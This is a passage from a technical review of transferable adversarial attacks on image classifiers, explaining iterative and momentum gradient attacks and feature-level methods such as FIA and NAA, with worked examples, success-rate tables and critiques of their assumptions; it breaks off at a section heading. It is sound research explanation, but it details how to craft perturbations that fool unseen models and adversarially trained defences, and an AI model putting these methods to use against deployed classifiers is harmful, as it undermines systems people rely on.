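# Gradients at intermediate layers as a guide to transferable adversarial perturbations

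## Transfer attacks, feature maps and gradients

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that has been altered very slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. A person may see it as faint noise or not see it at all. It can still work after the image is reproduced. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the network.

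Perturbations also carry over from one network to another, which makes them a practical worry. An attacker who cannot see inside a system can make the perturbation on another network for the same task and submit the result, without sending the system any trial queries. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a large benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), calls the network the attacker works on the surrogate model and the unseen one the victim model. Other papers call the surrogate the source, substitute or white-box model, and the victim the target or black-box model.

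The perturbation budget, ε, caps the change to any single pixel value. Without a cap the problem would be trivial, since anyone can fool a classifier by painting over the picture. The usual cap is 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, or 16/255 where pixels run from 0 to 1. Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16 or less because people perceive such changes as small noise, if at all.

The transfer success rate is the share of perturbed images that the victim misclassifies. Some authors, including Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, calculate it only over the images that fool the surrogate. The two figures can differ considerably. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, computed both for two copies of one network trained from different random starting points. For an attack that pushes each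 image towards its least likely class, 13% of the images that fooled the surrogate also fooled the victim, while the victim misclassified 32% of all the perturbed images. Part of the gap is presumably due to the victim's ordinary mistakes, since it mislabels about a fifth of clean images.

### The iterative attack and its momentum version

Most of the attacks discussed below share one optimisation routine. It needs a loss J(x, y), normally the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability. The gradient of J with respect to the image x tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign and takes one full step:

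x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Kurakin and colleagues, in their physical-world paper, split that step into many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM, which many papers call the basic iterative method or BIM:

x_{t+1} = Clip{ x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y)) }, starting from x_0 = x

Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. With T steps, the step size α is usually ε/T, so with ε = 16 and ten steps, each step moves a pixel by 1.6. A pixel ends exactly ε from its original value if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, and close to its original value if the sign alternates.

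Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running memory of past gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, has two lines:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇J(x_t, y) / ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

The method divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values because gradients differ in scale between iterations, and a single large one could otherwise dominate the total. The decay factor μ sets how long earlier gradients influence the update. At μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM. At μ = 1, a common setting, every earlier gradient keeps its full weight, so a late sign change in a pixel's gradient does not by itself reverse the direction of that pixel's update.

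### The usual test

Published comparisons mostly follow one recipe. The attacker perturbs 1,000 images compatible with ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, which the organisers of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks assembled. The budget is 16/255, the step size 1.6/255 and the number of steps ten. The attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. The networks that recur are these:

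- VGG-16 and VGG-19 are plain stacks of small convolutions, that is, filters that slide across the image.
- ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are deeper, with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output.
- Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 run filters of several sizes side by side, and Inception-ResNet-v2 adds shortcuts.
- MobileNet-v2 is a small convolutional network for phones.
- ViT, the basic vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another by attention.
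- PiT is a vision transformer that pools its patches into fewer, coarser ones with depth.
- Visformer mixes convolution with attention.
- Swin computes attention inside small windows that shift between layers.

In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues generate perturbations on ResNet-50 and test them on VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and the four transformers. They also test them on five defences, including an adversarially trained model, which learned to resist perturbed images by training on them. Papers from 2018 to 2022 use the Inception family more, and many of their results do not include transformers.

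### Why iteration overfits the surrogate

On the surrogate itself, ten small steps beat one large step easily. On other networks the order can reverse. These are success rates, in per cent, from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as surrogate:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
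| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

I-FGSM fools its surrogate almost every time but generally transfers worst. Dong and colleagues attribute this to opposite faults in FGSM and I-FGSM. FGSM takes a single step on the assumption that the loss is close to linear around the image. This assumption fails for large perturbations, so FGSM "underfits" even the surrogate. I-FGSM greedily increases the loss and settles in a poor local maximum specific to the surrogate's parameters. Momentum carries the search past some of these maxima. In their own results, however, perturbations from Inception-v4 fooled Inception-v3 slightly more often with I-FGSM (35.8%) than with FGSM (32.7%).

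Kurakin and colleagues, in their study of ImageNet models, had already suggested overfitting to specific parameters as a possible cause, but said they had not pursued it. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) provides more direct evidence by tracking the surrogate's and the victim's input gradients through a multi-step attack. Gradient alignment (the cosine similarity between two models' gradients for the same image) declines after some initial iterations, and the later steps improve the attack only against the surrogate.

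Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) observed in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* that as I-FGSM ran for more iterations on Inception-v3, its perturbations disturbed the network's internal activations less and also fooled Inception-v4 less often. With MI-FGSM, the internal disturbance did not decline in this way. This correlation does not establish a cause, but it suggested attacking the network's internal activations instead of its final output.

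### Feature maps and layer gradients

A classifier is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the output of the previous one. The feature map f_k(x) is the array of numbers that layer k outputs for an image x. In a convolutional network, this array has a height, a width and a number of channels, and each channel records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. In most of this literature, a feature is one entry of the array. The final layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

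The layer gradient is the derivative of the true class's logit with respect to f_k(x). Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

Δ_k = ∂l(x, t) / ∂f_k(x)

where l(x, t) is the logit for the true label t. It has the same shape as the feature map, so every feature receives one signed number.

A toy network shows how the layer gradient is computed. Suppose layer k outputs two features, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. The next layer computes h₁ = ReLU(3a₁ − 2a₂) = 4 and h₂ = ReLU(a₁ − 4a₂) = 0, where ReLU replaces negative values by zero. The logit is 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ = 2, so its derivatives with respect to h₁ and h₂ are 0.5 and 2. The ReLU for h₁ has a positive input, so its derivative is 1 and the 0.5 passes back unchanged. The ReLU for h₂ has an input of −2, so its derivative is 0 and h₂ contributes nothing to the gradient. Multiplying 0.5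 by the weights 3 and −2 gives a layer gradient of (1.5, −1) at layer k. This correctly predicts that raising a₁ by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.15, from 2 to 2.15.

An attacker using these values would decrease a₁ and increase a₂. But the values are a reliable guide only near the current activations. If a₁ rose to 4.5, the second ReLU would become active and the layer gradient would change to (3.5, −9).

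A backward pass through a deep network repeats this multiplication at every layer, so a single pass gives every layer gradient. I-FGSM also backpropagates from the loss to the pixels, but it uses only the gradient at the pixels.

### The first attacks on intermediate layers

The earliest feature-level attacks did not use the layer gradient. In *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Zhou, Hou and colleagues introduced TAP, which keeps the ordinary loss and adds the distance between the clean and perturbed feature maps, summed over many layers. They argued that in a deep network the gradient of the loss can shrink almost to nothing by the time it reaches the image, whereas the gradient of a distance measured at a middle layer passes back through fewer layers. They also argued that a large change in the middle layers will probably produce a large change at the output. TAP rescales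 each layer so that all contribute equally, takes square roots to keep a few large activations from dominating, and adds a term that favours smooth perturbations.

With Inception-v3 as surrogate, TAP cut the accuracy of Inception-v4 from 97.6% to 22.1%, while I-FGSM cut it to 67.7% and MI-FGSM to 47.3%. With VGG-16 as surrogate, TAP was slightly less effective than I-FGSM, leaving Inception-v4 with 28.1% accuracy compared with 24.5%. Zhou and colleagues report that gradients in VGG-16 are several orders of magnitude larger than in the more complex networks, so TAP had little gradient vanishing to counteract.

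Naseer and colleagues dropped the classification loss altogether. Their neural representation distortion method, NRDM, maximises

‖f_k(x_adv) − f_k(x)‖₂

at a single layer, the third convolution in the third block of VGG-16. The attack needs no labels, and they used it against object detectors and segmentation networks as well as classifiers. It begins from a randomly noised copy of the image, because the distance between two identical images is zero and offers no direction to climb. They tried several layers at once and found no notable gain for the extra computation.

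Both methods treat all movement in feature space as equally useful. The Feature Disruptive Attack in *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) is more selective. At each position in a feature map, it takes the mean activation across channels, then lowers the activations that started above that mean and raises those that started below. If three channels have activations of 5, 1 and 0, the mean is 2, so the attack lowers the first and raises the other two. Ganeshan and colleagues assume that high activations support the current prediction. They acknowledge that some do not, but call the assumption a usable approximation. They apply the rule at every non-linearity in the network and add up the results.

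Their main experiments are white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the network under attack, so they provide little evidence about transfer. They do show how much an output-level attack leaves intact. Images perturbed using an Inception-v3 classifier were fed to a caption generator built on a fine-tuned copy of that classifier. An ordinary iterative attack reduced the captions' quality score from 103 to 48, while the Feature Disruptive Attack reduced it to 4.9.

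The two methods have a mixed record as transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues ran both at one layer in their 2021 paper. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NRDM fooled Inception-v4 60.3% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the Feature Disruptive Attack and 41.6% for MI-FGSM. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, both methods did worse than MI-FGSM against most victims. Wang and colleagues were proposing a competing method, but their figures agree with the results for TAP in that disturbing the middle of a network helps with some surrogates and not with others.

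### Ranking features and ranking layers

Attacking a feature map requires choosing a layer and then choosing which features within it to disturb, and in which direction. Papers often don't distinguish between these two choices.

An attacker can use the layer gradient directly to choose which features to disturb. Its entries are all derivatives of the same logit with respect to entries of the same array, so the attacker can rank them. An importance-weighted attack does this, disturbing each feature in proportion to its estimated importance. To choose a layer, the attacker instead needs a single score per layer that is comparable across arrays of different shape and scale. In the toy network, the layer gradient is (1.5, −1) at one layer and (0.5, 2) at the next, and it is not obvious how to use those four numbers to choose between the layers.

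In practice, most methods choose the layer by means other than gradients. In the Feature Importance-aware Attack (2021), Wang and colleagues weighted features by an averaged layer gradient but chose the layer by testing a few middle ones. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) likewise scores individual neurons and finds the best layer in a separate experiment, where attacks on two middle stages of Inception-v3 transfer better than attacks on early or late ones. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) plots how strongly a perturbation disturbs each layer of the surrogate and chooses the layer at the last peak, a rule that does not use the logit's gradient. For *NAT* (2025), which disrupts individual neurons, the choice of layer is critical to transfer, and the best layer's position depends on the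 surrogate.

Some attacks use gradients to choose layers. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), an attack on language models that also accept images, computes a gradient for each candidate layer of several surrogates and selects layers by the consistency of their gradients rather than by their size.

The two choices also call for different experiments. To test whether a gradient picks out the right features, one changes the feature weights while keeping the layer fixed. Finding the layer that transfers best requires running the same attack at one layer after another (a layer sweep). To show that gradients predict the best layer, one must also compare the sweep with a gradient score computed beforehand on the surrogate alone. An importance-weighted attack can transfer very well at a layer that its designers found by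 trial rather than from gradients.

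## The view that the logit's gradient marks the features worth attacking

The layer gradient identifies the features that the surrogate's output depends on, at least near a given image. The case for weighting features by this gradient rests on the assumption that victim models depend on much the same features, so that damaging those features affects the victim models too.

### The first-order argument

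Treat the true class's logit as a function of the feature map alone. If an attack moves feature i by δ_i, the logit changes by roughly the gradient times the movement, summed over features:

l(f_k + δ) − l(f_k) ≈ Σ_i Δ_{k,i} · δ_i

Here Δ_{k,i} is the entry of the layer gradient for feature i. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), which presents a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, gives this expansion for all of a network's outputs in its appendix and includes the second-order and higher terms that the approximation drops.

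In the toy network of the previous section, the feature map is (2, 1), the logit is 2 and the layer gradient is (1.5, −1). Suppose an attack lowers a₁ by 0.5 and raises a₂ by 0.5. The formula predicts a fall of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the logit does fall from 2 to 0.75. If the attack instead raises a₁ by 0.4 and a₂ by 0.6, the feature map moves about as far (0.72 compared with 0.71), but the contributions of 0.6 and −0.6 cancel and the logit stays at 2. NRDM maximises distance alone, so its objective does not favour the damaging change over the harmless one. A real feature map can have hundreds of thousands of entries, so it can move in a great many directions without lowering the surrogate's logit.

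The gradient shows which way to move each feature and which features affect the logit most. For the direction, the Feature Disruptive Attack relied on a guess based on the size of the activation. If every feature can move by at most η, moving each one against the sign of its gradient gives the largest predicted fall in the logit, η · Σ_i |Δ_{k,i}|. If the limit is on total Euclidean distance, the largest predicted fall comes from moving each feature against its gradient, by a distance proportional to the gradient's size.

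All this holds for small changes, but attacks on feature maps make large ones. If the toy attack pushes the feature map to (0, 2), the formula predicts a logit of −2, but both ReLUs switch off and the logit stops at 0. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters in real networks comes from outside research on adversarial examples.

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) looked for the channels of a trained network that they could delete with the least harm. They took a VGG-16 retrained to recognise bird species, removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn and recorded the change in the loss. They then tried to predict the resulting ranking by scoring each channel by its gradient times its activation. This product is the first-order estimate of the effect of setting an activation to zero, as *A General Taylor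 Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) also derives. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and the measured effect averaged 0.73, compared with 0.56 for a ranking by mean activation. The gradient score's correlation ranged from 0.95 at the first layer to 0.54 at the eighth, and was 0.71 at the seventh, the VGG-16 layer that NRDM attacks. Deleting a channel is a drastic change, so these correlations are encouraging for ranking features within one layer of one network.

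Measurements in language models give this view less support. To learn what an internal component does, researchers replace its activation with the one from a slightly different prompt and see how the output changes. That takes a separate run for every component, so they often estimate the change as the gradient times the difference in activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with the true effects for fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five most influential components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Most of this error came from non-linearities later in the network. The estimated rankings were moderately accurate overall, with rank correlations from 0.35 to 0.72, but one attention head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by true effect ranked 27th by the gradient estimate.

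Adding the second-order term usually reduced Zhang and Wang's error, but in one case, where the activation changed a great deal, it more than doubled the error, from 22% to 47%. They also changed only one component at a time, whereas an attack changes the whole feature map at once, and a gradient leaves out the resulting interactions between features. The layer gradient is therefore better for ranking features roughly than for predicting how far the logit will fall.

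### The assumption of shared features

A gradient computed on the surrogate describes only the surrogate. It can help attack a victim network only if the two networks rely on corresponding features, and several papers since 2018 propose reasons to think they do.

*Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018), an early version of the intermediate-level attack, hypothesizes that networks represent low-level features similarly up to some layer, then begin to diverge. The attacker should therefore target the latest layer whose features are still common to most models. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) uses heat maps, which mark the regions of an image that support a classification. Different networks produce similar heat maps for the same image, so the attack is designed to draw the surrogate's heat map away from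 the object.

Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to the feature map in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, using gradients to decide which channels to corrupt. Gu and colleagues describe the calculation as treating each channel as one feature detector and pooling its gradients over all positions in the image.

In the 2021 paper that introduced the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), Wang and colleagues suppose that every good classifier learns features of the object because these raise accuracy. Each also learns "noisy" features of its own, since training rewards the use of any helpful signal in the images, including some that people can't see. An attack that distorts all features alike also distorts the surrogate's noisy ones, and so overfits to the surrogate. *TESSER* (2025), an attack that uses vision transformers as surrogates, makes a related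 formal assumption that the gradients of different models agree more at image patches that matter to the picture's meaning than at background patches.

These papers use the claim mainly to motivate an attack, though Wang and colleagues offer some visual evidence for it. Their supplement shows heat maps for randomly picked test images after various attacks. Older attacks move the surrogate's heat map off the object but usually leave the victims' maps on it, while FIA moves most of the victims' maps to the background as well. FIA would produce this pattern if it disrupted features that the models share. But the heat maps are for the true class, and such a map would probably drift on any image that the victim no longer assigns to that class, so the pictures may add little evidence beyond the success rates.

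### How FIA computes its weights

FIA starts from the layer gradient of the clean image. Wang and colleagues call this raw gradient noisy because its plot at the third convolution in the third block of VGG-16 shows isolated spikes and large values away from the object. They suggest that these reflect the particular solution the surrogate reached in training.

To suppress them, FIA computes the gradient on many damaged copies of the image. For each copy it draws a random mask M that sets each pixel to zero with probability p_d, normally 0.3, and keeps the rest. The object's structure and general texture survive, while the fine detail differs from copy to copy. FIA adds up the layer gradients from N = 30 copies and scales the total to unit length:

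Δ̄_k = (1/C) · Σ_n Δ_k(x ⊙ M_n), for n = 1 to N

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and C is the Euclidean length of the sum. The result, called the aggregate gradient, is the average of the 30 gradients, apart from its scale.

Suppose that one feature responds to the object and another to noise, and that three masked copies give these gradients:

| Feature | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Mean |
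|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Noise | 1.2 | −1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

When the weights are scaled to unit length, the first copy alone gives more weight to the noise feature (0.8) than to the object feature (0.6). The averages give 0.11 to the noise and 0.99 to the object. If the noise gradients were independent between copies and centred on zero, their average over N copies would typically be 1/√N the size of the noise gradient on one copy, or about 18% for 30 copies. The real reduction is presumably smaller, because any two copies share about half of the image's pixels.

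Averaging removes whatever changes with the mask. Wang and colleagues further assume that this is the same as whatever is peculiar to the surrogate. But a surrogate could respond to some background texture as steadily as it does to the object, and the gradient for that texture would then survive the averaging even if no other network used the texture.

### How FIA attacks

With the weights in hand, FIA minimises a simple loss:

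L(x_adv) = Σ Δ̄_k ⊙ f_k(x_adv)

This lowers features with positive weights, which support the true class, and raises features with negative weights, which count against it. FIA computes the weights once, from masked copies of the clean image, and uses them throughout the attack. It then applies the momentum update of MI-FGSM with the usual settings, but steps down the gradient of L instead of up the gradient of J. The constant C does not affect the final image, because the update divides each gradient by its size.

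The loss is closely related to the first-order formula. Subtracting its value on the clean image, which is a constant, leaves

Σ Δ̄_k ⊙ (f_k(x_adv) − f_k(x))

This is the predicted change in the logit, computed with the aggregate gradient instead of the raw one. FIA therefore searches for the image with the largest predicted fall in the logit.

With the raw gradient as weights, FIA's first step would be the same as that of an ordinary attack that lowers the true class's logit, since the chain rule gives both the same gradient at the pixels. The two attacks would diverge from the second step. The ordinary attack recomputes the gradient through the entire surrogate at each step, so it tracks how the gradient through the upper layers changes. FIA recomputes only the part from the pixels to layer k, which may be one reason it fits the surrogate less tightly.

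Later attacks adopted the aggregate gradient with small changes. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) uses it in targeted attacks, which try to make the victim model output a chosen wrong label. The method masks patches instead of single pixels and smooths the averaged gradients, on the grounds that the regions a network uses to tell classes apart tend to cluster.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested FIA on the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, with four surrogates and seven ordinary victims. These are the transfer success rates, in per cent, against Inception-v4:

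| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | NRDM | PIDIM | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 41.6 | 60.3 | 70.5 | 83.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 52.5 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 77.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 48.2 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 81.1 |
| VGG-16 | 81.1 | 72.8 | 89.5 | 95.6 |

PIDIM, a strong output-level attack of the time, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient and spreads the perturbation over patches. Excluding attacks on the surrogate itself, FIA beat all six competing attacks on 23 of the 24 pairs of surrogate and victim. Wang and colleagues put the average gain at 9.5 points. The exception is in the table, where PIDIM leads by half a point with Inception-ResNet-v2 as surrogate. When Inception-ResNet-v2 was also the victim, FIA succeeded less often than MI-FGSM (89.2% compared with 99.3%), as one would expect of an attack that overfits less.

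FIA needs 30 extra gradient computations per image, so ten steps of FIA take more computation than ten steps of another method. In the supplement, the competitors therefore run for 40 steps. Against Inception-v4, with Inception-v3 as surrogate, this raised NRDM from 60.3% to 74.8% and lowered MI-FGSM to 37.3%. More than half of FIA's lead over NRDM on this pair was thus due to the extra computation. Against VGG-16, NRDM gained little from the extra steps and reached 42.9%, compared with 71.4% for FIA.

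The supplement also includes SI-NI-TI-DIM, which combines several input transformations with a modified form of momentum and doesn't use feature maps. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, it did nearly as well as FIA against Inception-v4 (82.4% to FIA's 83.5%) and better against VGG-16 (80.7% to 71.4%). Adding FIA to it raised its results to 89.8% against Inception-v4 and 90.8% against VGG-16. So weighting features was only one way to get good transfer in 2021, but it contributed something the others lacked.

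These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues, a separate team, warn that some earlier studies may not have compared attacks fairly. The main FIA result has held up. The supplement to *SMP-Attack* repeated the test from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 in 2025, and FIA again reached 83.5%, although two newer feature-level attacks reached 92.9% and 95.8%.

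### Adversarially trained victims and the choice of settings

Adversarially trained models are harder to fool, and FIA's success against them depended heavily on the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, Wang and colleagues report that FIA fooled an adversarially trained Inception-v3 54.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for MI-FGSM. The hardest victim was an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on perturbations from several other networks. FIA fooled it 23.5% of the time, less often than the best combination of output-level techniques (31.4%). With VGG-16 as surrogate, FIA fooled the same two victims 87.8% and 70.8% of the time, respectively. When FIA attacked four surrogates together, two ResNets and two VGGs, its success rates on five adversarially trained victims ranged from 75.8% to 90.9%.

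FIA did much worse against a defence that cleans the image with a trained denoiser before classifying it. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA's success rate was 15.4%, compared with 51.0% for SI-NI-TI-DIM, according to the supplement.

Wang and colleagues tuned the drop probability p_d over the range 0.1 to 0.5 and the number of copies N over the range 5 to 40, again with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. More copies raised the success rate, with diminishing returns. Dropping half of the pixels cut the success rate sharply, which they attribute to the loss of important structure. The best drop probability was 0.2 to 0.3 for ordinary victim models and about 0.1 for adversarially trained ones.

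They chose these values by looking at success rates on victim models, and the published results use a different p_d for each kind of victim. An attacker who cannot query the victim would have to guess which kind it is. But each setting had a roughly consistent effect across the four victims tested, so an attacker could tune the settings on other networks and hope the result carries over.

### What the loss ablation isolates

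FIA's success does not by itself show that the gradient weights are responsible, since the attack also benefits from momentum and a well-chosen layer. Wang and colleagues therefore compared three losses, each of which the attacker maximises:

L₁ = Σ |f_k(x) − f_k(x_adv)|

L₂ = Σ Δ_clean ⊙ (f_k(x) − f_k(x_adv))

L₃ = Σ Δ̄_k ⊙ (f_k(x) − f_k(x_adv))

L₁ has no weights and rewards any movement of the features. L₂ uses the raw gradient of the clean image. L₃ uses the aggregate gradient and is equivalent to FIA's loss. L₃ performs best by a large margin in every case, though Wang and colleagues report the results in a bar chart without printed numbers.

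L₂ and L₃ differ only in their weights, so averaged gradients are evidently better weights than the gradient of the clean image. Moving from L₁ to L₂ changes two things, because the gradient gives each feature both a sign, which determines whether the attack should lower or raise it, and a size, which determines how much it counts. A loss that used only the signs would have separated these two effects. Without that comparison, part of the benefit that FIA's supporters attribute to finding the important features could come from pushing every feature in the right direction.

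The ablation also does not show why averaging helps. Wang and colleagues explain the benefit as filtering out features peculiar to the surrogate. Another possibility is that slopes averaged over a neighbourhood predict the effect of a large change better than the slope at a single point, which would help even if the two networks shared all their features.

A small experiment in the supplement complicates their account. When FIA used Inception-v3 to attack Inception-v4, replacing the random masks with Gaussian noise, a median filter, Gaussian smoothing or JPEG compression cut its success rate from 83.5% to between 59.8% and 65.8%, about the level of NRDM, which has no gradient weights. Smoothing and compression meet the account's criteria for a transformation, since they blur fine detail and largely preserve structure. They may have failed because, at a fixed setting, they produce the same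 copy every time and leave nothing to average. But Gaussian noise does vary between copies, and it reached only 65.8%.

### From features to layers

If a large gradient marks a feature worth attacking, a layer with many large gradients should be worth attacking too. The first-order formula seems to support this, because when each feature can move by up to η, the largest predicted fall in the logit is η times the sum of the absolute gradients. A layer with a larger sum therefore looks more vulnerable. An attacker could score every layer of the surrogate in one backward pass and skip the usual search for a target layer. *Season* (2026), an attack that works directly on the input gradient, lists the need to choose target layers among the drawbacks of FIA and similar methods.

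FIA does not take this further step. It uses a middle layer found by trial. Wang and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that early layers do not yet represent the features that distinguish classes and that late layers are too specific to one model.

The step also requires gradients from different layers to be on a common scale. In the toy network, the absolute gradients sum to 2.5 at both layers, which makes them equally good targets, but the Euclidean length is greater at the later layer (2.06 versus 1.80). When Molchanov and colleagues ranked channels across all of VGG-16, the correlation fell to 0.14, from 0.73 within layers. It returned to 0.73 once they rescaled the scores in each layer to unit length, which erases any difference in overall size between layers. Their measurements concern pruning, so they don't settle what happens in transfer attacks, but a layer score of this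 kind would depend on the very size differences they had to remove.

A more basic difficulty is that the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, not features. Suppose a small change to the image lowers a₁ by 0.1 and raises a₂ by 0.1 in the toy network. The gradient at that layer predicts a logit change of −0.15 − 0.1 = −0.25. At the next layer, h₁ falls by 0.5 and h₂ stays at zero, so the predicted change is 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25. By the chain rule, the predictions agree at every layer that all paths from image to logit pass through. For a given small change to the pixels, the first-order argument therefore gives no reason to prefer one layer over another. A reason has to come from elsewhere, such as how the network behaves under larger changes or which of its features the victim models share.

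## Refined measures of feature importance

FIA estimates the importance of each feature from gradients at 30 lightly masked copies of the image. Most later attacks keep its loss, a weighted sum of features, but change the images used to compute the gradients. The reasons given for this change differ between papers and are not always consistent with each other.

### Saturation

A feature can matter a great deal even though its gradient at the image is zero. Suppose layer k outputs two features, a and b, both equal to 4, and the logit is

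l = min(a, 1) + 0.5b = 3

A network can implement the ceiling on a with a ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − a). Since a is far above the ceiling, small changes to it don't change the logit, and the layer gradient is (0, 0.5). But setting a to zero lowers the logit from 3 to 2, so a supplies a third of the score, and an attack that weights features by the gradient gives it zero weight. This is usually called gradient saturation.

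Whether an attacker should care about a saturated feature is less obvious. On the surrogate, lowering a by less than 3 has no effect. Attacking the feature makes sense only if the perturbation is large enough to push it below the ceiling, or if the victim uses a similar feature that is not saturated at the same point.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, criticizes FIA mainly for saturation, which it describes as a problem with the gradient at the original image. This is accurate for the raw gradient but not quite for FIA, which averages gradients over masked copies of the image, as the paper acknowledges in describing its experiments. Masking may relieve saturation a little, but if dropping 30% of the pixels lowered a by 30%, a would still be 2.8 and its gradient would still be zero.

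### Attribution along a path from black

The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) therefore collects gradients much further from the image. It adapts attribution, an existing technique for explaining networks, which gives each neuron a signed share of the output.

Let x′ be a baseline image, normally a black one, and let x_α = x′ + α(x − x′) be the image a fraction α of the way from x′ to x. With a black baseline, x_α is the photograph dimmed to brightness α. The total attribution is

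A = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(x_α) dα

where F is the network's output for the class and i runs over pixels. The integral averages each pixel's gradient over all levels of brightness. The factor in front is the distance that the pixel travels. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, A equals F(x) − F(x′), which is close to F(x) if the output for a black image is close to zero.

The pixels affect the output through the features of layer k, so the chain rule splits A among those features. Writing a_j for feature j, its share is

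A_j = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a_j(x_α) · [Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∂a_j/∂x_i(x_α)] dα

The term before the brackets is the layer gradient at the dimmed image. The term in brackets is the rate at which feature j grows as the image brightens. These shares add up to A whichever layer the attacker picks.

In the example, suppose b grows in proportion to brightness, so b = 4α, while a stays at zero until the image is half bright and then climbs steadily to 4. The gradient for b is always 0.5, so its share is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The gradient for a is 1 until a reaches the ceiling, at α = 0.625, and 0 afterwards, so only the growth from 0 to 1 counts and the share of a is 1. The two shares add up to 3, the value of the logit, and a now receives credit even though its gradient at the image is 0.

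### The zero-covariance assumption

NAA approximates the integral with an average over n = 30 evenly spaced dimmed images. One backward pass per image gives the layer gradient for every feature. Zhang, Wu and colleagues calculate that finding the growth rates would take much more computation, with a separate gradient for every feature, or nearly a million per dimmed image.

They avoid this cost with an assumption. For each feature, the 30 images yield a sequence of gradients g and a sequence of growth rates s. For any two such sequences,

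mean(g · s) = mean(g) · mean(s) + cov(g, s)

Zhang, Wu and colleagues set the covariance to zero. The mean growth rate along the path is just the total change in the feature, so the share becomes

A_j ≈ (a_j(x) − a_j(x′)) · (1/n) Σ_m ∂F/∂a_j(x_m)

where x_m is the m-th dimmed image. NAA thus multiplies the change in activation by the average gradient along the path, which the paper calls integrated attention.

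They justify the assumption by saying that the layers before k and the layers after k are independent of each other in most traditional networks. The two parts have separate weights, but the covariance is between the values they compute on the same 30 images, and separate weights do not stop those values from varying together. As the image brightens, the features grow and switch ReLUs in the later layers on and off, which changes the gradient.

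The assumption is exact for a feature that grows in proportion to brightness, since a constant sequence has no covariance with anything. It fails for a feature that switches on partway:

| Feature | Gradient at the image | Exact share | NAA's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 4 × 0.625 = 2.5 |
| b | 0.5 | 2 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |

NAA's product ranks a above b, although b contributes twice as much. The products also add up to 4.5 instead of 3. Zhang, Wu and colleagues recommend attribution partly because the shares add up to the output, but their approximation doesn't preserve this property. For a, the product is further from the exact share than zero would be, although the attack at least no longer misses the feature.

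The assumption also saves less computation than it appears to. NAA already computes each feature's activation on every dimmed image to get the gradients. Multiplying each gradient by the change in activation from one dimmed image to the next, then adding up the results, approximates the feature's exact share with no further backward passes.

A second defence of the assumption is that it improves transfer. The argument is that if a victim differed from the surrogate only in its later layers, weights that tied the early and late layers together would overfit to the surrogate. Zhang, Wu and colleagues offer the transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 as partial support. A direct test would compare the attack using exact shares with the attack using approximate ones, but their ablations vary only the layer, the number of steps and the treatment of positive and negative shares.

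### How NAA differs from FIA in use

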